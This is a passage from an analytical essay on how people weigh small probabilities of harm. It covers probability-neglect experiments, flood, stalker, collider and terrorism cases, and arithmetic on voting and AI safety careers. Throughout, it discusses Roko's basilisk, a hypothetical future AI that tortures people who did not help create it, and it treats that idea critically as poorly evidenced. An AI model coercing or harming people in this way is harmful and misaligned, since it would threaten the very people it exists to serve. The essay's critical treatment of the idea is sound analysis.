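People would pay 18 times as much to avoid a 99% chance of losing money as to avoid a 1% chance, but less than one and a half times as much when the risk was a shock. If the $7 they would pay to remove a 1% chance of a shock reflects how bad the shock is, a certain shock would be as bad as losing $700, but their answer for a 99% chance implies about $10. Most of the $7 seems to be for removing the possibility of a shock, however likely it is.

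The study was small and the shocks were imaginary. In a companion experiment, people preferred $50 to a kiss from their favourite film star if both were certain, but preferred the kiss if each had only a 1% chance. Many Labs 2, a project that repeated 28 published experiments with thousands of people around the world, reported in 2018 that it did not find the original effect when it repeated the kiss experiment. It did not repeat the shock experiment.

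Other evidence suggests that strong feelings make people pay less attention to probabilities. In *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice* (2014), Thorsten Pachur, Ralph Hertwig and Roland Wolkewitz had people choose between drugs with different possible side effects, and between gambles with matching losses of money. Many people weighed the losses of money by their probabilities, but when choosing between drugs they more often just avoided the one with the worst side effect, even if that drug was less likely to cause harm.

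In a 2002 article titled "Probability Neglect", the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that when people vividly picture a terrible outcome, they tend to think about how bad it would be and forget to ask how likely it is. In his small study, law students said how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from drinking water. A gruesome description of the cancer raised the amounts they gave and made a tenfold difference in the risk matter less to them.

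People can pay too little for protection against a small risk, as well as too much. In laboratory experiments reported in *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards* (1993), Gary McClelland, William Schulze and Don Coursey had people bid for insurance. When the chance of a loss was 1%, many bid nothing, while others bid several times the expected loss. Few bids fell in between, so the average was typical of hardly anyone. People who hear about the basilisk may split the same way, with most ignoring it and a few unable to stop thinking about it.

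How much people will pay also depends on how researchers ask. *Valuing insurance against small probability risks* (2024), a meta-analysis (a statistical study that combines earlier ones), found that answers varied by country and by whether people took part in a laboratory. The extinction surveys showed similar variation, although here researchers usually told people the probabilities.

These experiments show that a strong urge to remove a danger is poor evidence of how likely it is, since people may feel much the same urge at 1% as at 99%. They don't show that a frightened person's estimate is wrong. Torture is far more vivid than a harmless shock, so anyone afraid of the basilisk has good reason to estimate the probability difference separately from the fear.

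### Reports of harm

Thinking about a danger can hurt people even if the danger isn't real. Yudkowsky wrote in his notice about Roko's post that it had harmed some readers, and Roko said he wished he had never learned about the ideas behind it. These statements don't show how many people suffered or how badly.

Some news coverage has connected the basilisk with killings. Ziz LaSota, an American blogger who wrote about the idea, attracted a small group of followers whom others called the Zizians. Investigators have linked people associated with the group to several killings in the United States between 2022 and early 2025, including the shooting of a Border Patrol agent in Vermont. Police arrested LaSota in Maryland in February 2025 on charges that included trespassing and obstructing officers but not murder, the Associated Press reported at the time.

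LaSota's interest in the basilisk is documented, but the claim that it contributed to the violence is an inference. The group also had strong beliefs about other subjects, including the treatment of animals, and some of its conflicts had more ordinary causes. One person killed was a California landlord who had been trying to evict several of the group's associates over unpaid rent.

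## Whether targeting is what makes the difference

The basilisk punishes particular people, whereas a flood can reach anyone who lives near the river. But they differ in other ways too. Long records support the flood estimate, barriers are known to make flooding less likely, and the homeowner can't make the river less likely to rise by adopting a policy. Any of these differences might explain why the flood deserves more weight. To find out which ones matter, we need cases that have some of them but not others.

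| | Well evidenced | Speculative |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted | A stalker, or the persecution of a minority | Roko's basilisk |
| Untargeted | A flood | The fear that a particle collider would destroy the Earth |

### Stalkers and persecuted minorities

Suppose a former colleague has sent a woman two hundred messages and has now started waiting outside her flat. She thinks there is a 1% chance that he will attack her this year. The danger is targeted at her alone, since he has no interest in attacking anyone else, but nobody would tell her to take it less seriously than a 1% chance of a flood. Unlike someone who fears the basilisk, she has good evidence that the person who might harm her cares who she is and can find her.

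She may be less sure what to do, because a court order might stop one stalker and enrage another. Moving to an address her stalker doesn't know is more likely to help.

The evidence of persecution can be even stronger. During the Second World War the United States interned Japanese Americans. *Precaution Against Terrorism* (Stern and Wiener, 2006) mentions this as an example of how severe security measures can be. A family that had seen the government take its neighbours away had strong evidence that it would be taken too. Neither obedience nor a policy of refusing threats would have protected the family, because the government was acting on their ancestry and not on anything they had done.

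People can avoid a targeted punishment by not doing what it punishes. If a city fines every driver who doesn't pay for parking and no one else, then paying lowers a driver's chance of a fine from 100% to zero. Few precautions against earthquakes work that well. Targeting can therefore strengthen the case for acting, provided that the punisher exists and behaves as expected.

### Colliders and cosmic rays

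The fear of particle colliders involves no punisher. In 1999, before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider started up on Long Island, people worried that it might create black holes. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was not credible, according to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of attempts to stop such experiments. In 2008 the German chemist Otto Rössler sued CERN, the European physics laboratory, over its Large Hadron Collider. Leben recalls in *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager* that most physicists called a disaster extremely unlikely, but none called it completely impossible.

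Their best evidence came from cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have been hitting the Moon for billions of years. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* points out that these collisions resemble the ones in the collider and have not caused a disaster. CERN's safety group made a similar argument in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008), noting that some cosmic rays hit the Earth's atmosphere with more energy than the Large Hadron Collider can produce.

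One objection is that anything a cosmic ray produced would move very fast and might pass straight through the Moon, while two beams colliding head-on could leave something dangerous almost at rest. CERN's group replied that stable black holes produced by cosmic rays would stop inside the Earth or other bodies in space, which have survived.

Critics could still ask how low the risk had to be. Ord and colleagues, who had warned that any safety argument might contain a mistake, calculated the risk that would keep expected deaths below 1,000. With 6.5 billion people alive, the chance of disaster had to be below about one in 6.5 million. If the safety argument had a one in 10,000 chance of a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given such a flaw had to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low, and wanted experts from outside physics to examine the question.

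So a speculative danger does not get as much weight as a flood just because it is untargeted. Most physicists dismissed the collider danger, and even the people who wanted more research did so because it might kill everyone and a mistake was possible. But unlike with the basilisk, physicists could check the fear against collisions that had already happened, and it was clear that leaving the collider off would prevent the disaster. Leaving it off would also have meant losing discoveries such as the Higgs boson, which CERN confirmed in 2012.

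The next table compares the five cases.

| Danger | Is there evidence for a mechanism? | Is it known which act lowers the risk? | How much can one person change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalker | Yes, from his behaviour | Partly, since some responses might provoke him | Perhaps a lot |
| Persecution | Yes, from laws and arrests | Often, for example leaving the country | A lot for their own family, little for everyone else |
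| Flood | Yes, from records and physics | Yes | A lot for their own house |
| Basilisk | Only disputed reasoning about a future AI | No | Nobody knows |
| Collider disaster | Some theories allow it, but cosmic rays are evidence against it | Yes, leaving the machine off | Almost nothing, unless they run the laboratory |

Whether a danger is targeted does not fully explain whether a small chance of it should change behaviour. The stalker is a targeted danger, like the basilisk, but has more in common with the flood, which is untargeted. The collider is also untargeted, but most people could do very little about it even if the danger were real.

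### The one percent doctrine

Critics have accused the US government of giving far too much weight to a small chance of a targeted attack. In November 2001, intelligence officials told Vice President Dick Cheney that Osama bin Laden had met Pakistani nuclear scientists shortly before the 11 September attacks. According to the journalist Ron Suskind, Cheney answered that even a 1% chance that such scientists were helping al-Qaida get a nuclear weapon had to count as "a certainty, in terms of our response". Suskind says this principle guided the administration for years. The quotation is his account of what Cheney said, taken from his book *The One Percent Doctrine*, and he read the passage aloud in a PBS NewsHour piece of the same name.

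The argument for acting early was serious. During the Cold War, the United States could deter the Soviet Union by threatening to retaliate. Stern and Wiener explain why this seemed unlikely to work against terrorists who had no territory to attack and were willing to die. A nuclear bomb in a city could kill hundreds of thousands of people, and proof that terrorists had one might come too late. Because a government will sometimes misjudge such threats, it could reasonably prefer a false alarm to a missed attack.

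The ordinary expected value rule already allows for this. If an attack has a 1% chance of happening, a precaution that prevents it is worth taking whenever it does less than a hundredth as much harm as the attack would. The doctrine leaves out this discount for probability. Suppose an attack would kill 100,000 people, and a military operation would prevent it but kill 5,000. At a 1% chance, the operation prevents 1,000 deaths on average and causes 5,000. Someone who treats the attack as certain compares 5,000 deaths with 100,000 and orders the operation.

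Jeremy Waldron, reviewing Cass Sunstein's *Worst-Case Scenarios* in the London Review of Books in 2008, observed that many people find the doctrine liberating because they no longer have to work out how likely anything is. He thought this also made it dangerous. Many opponents of torture would make an exception for a prisoner who knows where a nuclear bomb is about to go off. If a 1% chance counts as certainty, officials could torture a hundred prisoners when they expected only one to know anything.

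### Risks that precautions create

Sunstein's main criticism is that precautions can cause catastrophes too. *Quick Note on Sunstein and the Precautionary Principle*, a post on a legal blog, quotes his objection that a universal one percent doctrine would probably lead to "paralysis". The doctrine would forbid anything with a 1% chance of significant harm, which might include doing nothing.

He calls the dangers that a precaution creates or increases "substitute risks". The United States could close its borders to keep out a smuggled nuclear weapon, but this might kill thousands of people by increasing global poverty, according to a review of the book in City Journal. Waldron's example is the invasion of Iraq, whose supporters wanted to remove the chance that Saddam Hussein would give terrorists weapons of mass destruction. Saddam turned out not to have any, and the war led to the deaths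 of tens or hundreds of thousands of Iraqis.

Iraq is an imperfect test of the doctrine because, as Waldron says, very few of the people who thought Iraq might have these weapons would have put the chance as low as 1%. But even if the chance were one in three, a government would need to compare the danger with the likely results of a war.

Sunstein did not think leaders should ignore a 1% chance. He wrote that a 1% chance of 10,000 deaths deserves no less attention than a 50% chance of 200 deaths. Each comes to 100 deaths on average. He objected to counting the harm on only one side.

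Untargeted dangers have substitute risks as well. Strict rules on genetically modified crops might prevent an ecological disaster but leave people hungry, and long safety trials delay drugs that would have saved lives. Sunstein also noticed that the reasoning attributed to Cheney would support aggressive action on climate change, which the administration resisted. One could defend the different treatment on the grounds that a single attack differs from damage that builds up over decades. *On the Divergent American Reactions to Terrorism and Climate Change* (Sunstein, 2007) explains the difference partly by psychology. The public had a vivid example of terrorism and felt outrage about it, while climate change had produced nothing similar. If Sunstein is right, people tend to give targeted dangers too much weight compared with untargeted ones, which is the reverse of how most people respond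 to the basilisk.

Precautions can also change what attackers do, as Stern and Wiener warn governments, whereas a flood barrier has no comparable effect on a river. Suppose an invasion halves one group's chance of getting a bomb, from 1% to 0.5%, but angers people elsewhere so much that new groups form with a combined 0.7% chance of getting one. The total chance rises from 1% to about 1.2%, so the invasion has made an attack more likely.

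Leben argues that never building AI, the most drastic precaution against it, carries a substitute risk, because humanity might need a superintelligent AI to survive some other threat. He treats extinction as infinitely bad in both cases, so he concludes that the two dangers cancel and that the ordinary benefits of AI favour building it. This argument has the same weakness as the claim that rival gods cancel whatever their probabilities. If extinction is equally bad either way, and AI is ten times as likely to cause it as to prevent it, building AI is the more dangerous choice.

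### When the disaster is likely but one person can do little

The one percent doctrine gives a small probability too much weight. When the probability of a disaster is large, people can make a different mistake by assuming that anything they do about it must be worthwhile.

Some critics say that people who work on AI safety have fallen for a Pascal's mugging. A common reply, made in *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, is that a 10% chance of human extinction is an ordinary probability. Thornley (2026) argues in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* that this reply misses the point. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) He imagines that God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in an alley offers to make it land heads in exchange for your wallet. The 50% chance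 of hell gives you no reason to pay, because the stranger almost certainly can't influence the coin.

In the LessWrong discussion of the post, a participant suggested replacing the coin with an asteroid that has an even chance of hitting the Earth, which may help readers who find it hard to reason about a story with God in it. The stranger now says he can deflect the asteroid in exchange for the wallet. This is still a mugging, although the danger is untargeted. Astronomers could have excellent evidence for the danger, but paying the stranger would be as foolish as before, because there is no evidence that handing over the wallet would change the asteroid's path.

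Thornley thinks people who work on AI safety do have such a connection, because almost everyone is at most about four introductions away from a president or the head of an AI company. But if each of the four people has a 1 in 100 chance of passing on an idea effectively, the idea has only a 1 in 100 million chance of getting through.

### Voting and other joint efforts

A one in 100 million chance can matter, as elections show. Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, estimated the chance that one vote would decide the 2008 US presidential election. For each state, they multiplied the chance that its result would settle the election by the chance that its vote would be tied in that case. The chance of one vote being decisive was about 1 in 10 million in the four states where a vote mattered most, and 1 in 60 million for the average voter.

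To see what such a vote is worth, the Star Tribune's *Statistically speaking, does it make sense for you to vote?* supposes that the better candidate would improve life by the equivalent of $100 for each of 300 million people. The total benefit is $30 billion, so the average vote is worth

$30 billion ÷ 60 million = $500.

In the four closest states, a vote is worth $3,000. Almost all of that value goes to other people, so a selfish voter has very little reason to vote. Someone who cares about everyone else has a good reason to spend an hour at a polling station, even though their vote will almost certainly not change the result.

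In a comment on *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, Chappell points out that the size of the electorate hardly changes the expected value of voting. With twice as many voters, each has roughly half the chance of being decisive, but the result affects twice as many people. He concludes that even an extremely small probability can be a good reason to act if a well-understood model supports it. A mugger's promise may have the same expected value, but there are no polls or past results for estimating the chance that he will keep it.

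The same arithmetic works for AI safety if we make up the inputs. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe that would kill 8 billion people, and 10,000 people working on safety would together reduce that chance to 9%.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths if nobody works on safety | 10% × 8 billion | 800 million |
| Lives saved on average by all 10,000 people | 1% × 8 billion | 80 million |
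| Average change in the probability per person | 1% ÷ 10,000 | One in a million |
| Lives saved on average per person | 80 million ÷ 10,000 | 8,000 |

A career that saved 8,000 lives on average would be extraordinary, but 8,000 is a hundred-thousandth of the 800 million deaths a person might have in mind when deciding to join. The next person to join may also achieve less than the average, because others have already done the most useful work. If they achieve a hundredth as much, they reduce the risk by one in 100 million and save 80 lives on average. Both probabilities are above the rough threshold of one in a billion in Tarsney's argument about stochastic dominance, so the argument would support choosing this work over saving one life for certain.

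The weak point is the assumption that 10,000 people would reduce the risk by one percentage point. Voters know that enough votes will elect a candidate, but nobody knows that enough safety researchers will reduce the risk. People in the field suspect some respected projects of making a catastrophe more likely, though they disagree about which ones. If a person has a 60% chance of reducing the risk by one in a million and a 40% chance of increasing it by the same amount, the expected reduction is only one in 5 million, or 1,600 lives, and it falls to zero if the two chances are equal.

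Wiblin (2015), in *Saying 'AI safety research is a Pascal's Mugging' isn't a strong response*, compares AI safety research with looking for a malaria cure or containing Ebola, where one more person also has a small but real chance of making a difference. He seems right that critics should argue about whether the research helps, which is open to dispute, instead of dismissing it as a mugging.

Another participant in the LessWrong discussion noted that the "10% is an ordinary probability" reply is often about what governments should do. Thornley agreed that the reply works much better for governments, because few people doubt that a government could change the risk. Similarly, when the asteroid 2024 YR4 briefly had a 3% chance of hitting the Earth, a space agency could do something useful about it, unlike most people.

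The cases also differ in what would happen if everyone acted the same way. A million extra votes for one candidate can change an election, but a million people who give their wallets to a mugger who has no magic powers achieve nothing. If everyone who could build the basilisk helped, it would arrive sooner, and nobody knows whether it would punish anyone. If they all refused, it would never exist and so could not punish anyone. One person can't bring about that refusal, but the comparison makes it hard to see helping as a contribution to everyone's safety.

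### Changing the target and nothing else

We can test this more directly by changing only whether the danger is targeted. Suppose a company controls the dam above the homeowner's town and sometimes floods the houses of people who haven't paid it a levy. According to its records, non-payers have a 1% chance of a flood each year and payers have none. The homeowner would still lose 10,000 units in a flood, so avoiding that risk is still worth up to 100 units, the same as when the danger was untargeted.

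We can also remove the targeting from the basilisk story by having the future AI torture one person in every thousand, chosen at random. The evidence for this AI is just as poor, and now people can do nothing to improve their own chances. It would be strange to make greater sacrifices because of this story than because of the original.

Targeting therefore does not in itself justify giving a danger less weight. A targeted punishment depends on extra conditions, and poor evidence for them makes the punishment less probable, but that reduction belongs in the estimate of its probability. A person who has already allowed for these conditions, and still believes that disobedience raises the chance of punishment by one percentage point, can't discount the punishment again for being targeted.

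Not knowing whether an action would reduce a danger or increase it is a separate problem, because it can remove the reason to act even when the danger is fairly likely. The person who fears the basilisk has this problem, and so did officials who had to guess which effect an invasion would have on terrorism.

Unlike the river, the dam company may be flooding houses only because most people then pay. If the whole town refused, the company might stop, so the homeowner has to consider what paying would encourage as well as this year's risk. The evidence on ransoms suggests that paying can encourage further demands, though one victim's refusal may achieve little.

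This consideration applies when someone causes harm to get people to do something and would stop if it didn't work. Not every targeted danger is like this. The interned families, for example, could not have discouraged the government by refusing anything. Mass phishing does fit, even though it is untargeted, because the criminals would give up if nobody ever paid.

Some people would refuse to obey the dam company or the basilisk because it is wrong to reward a bully. This moral reason would be just as good if the punishment were certain, so it can't explain why a 1% chance of punishment should count for less than a 1% chance of a flood.
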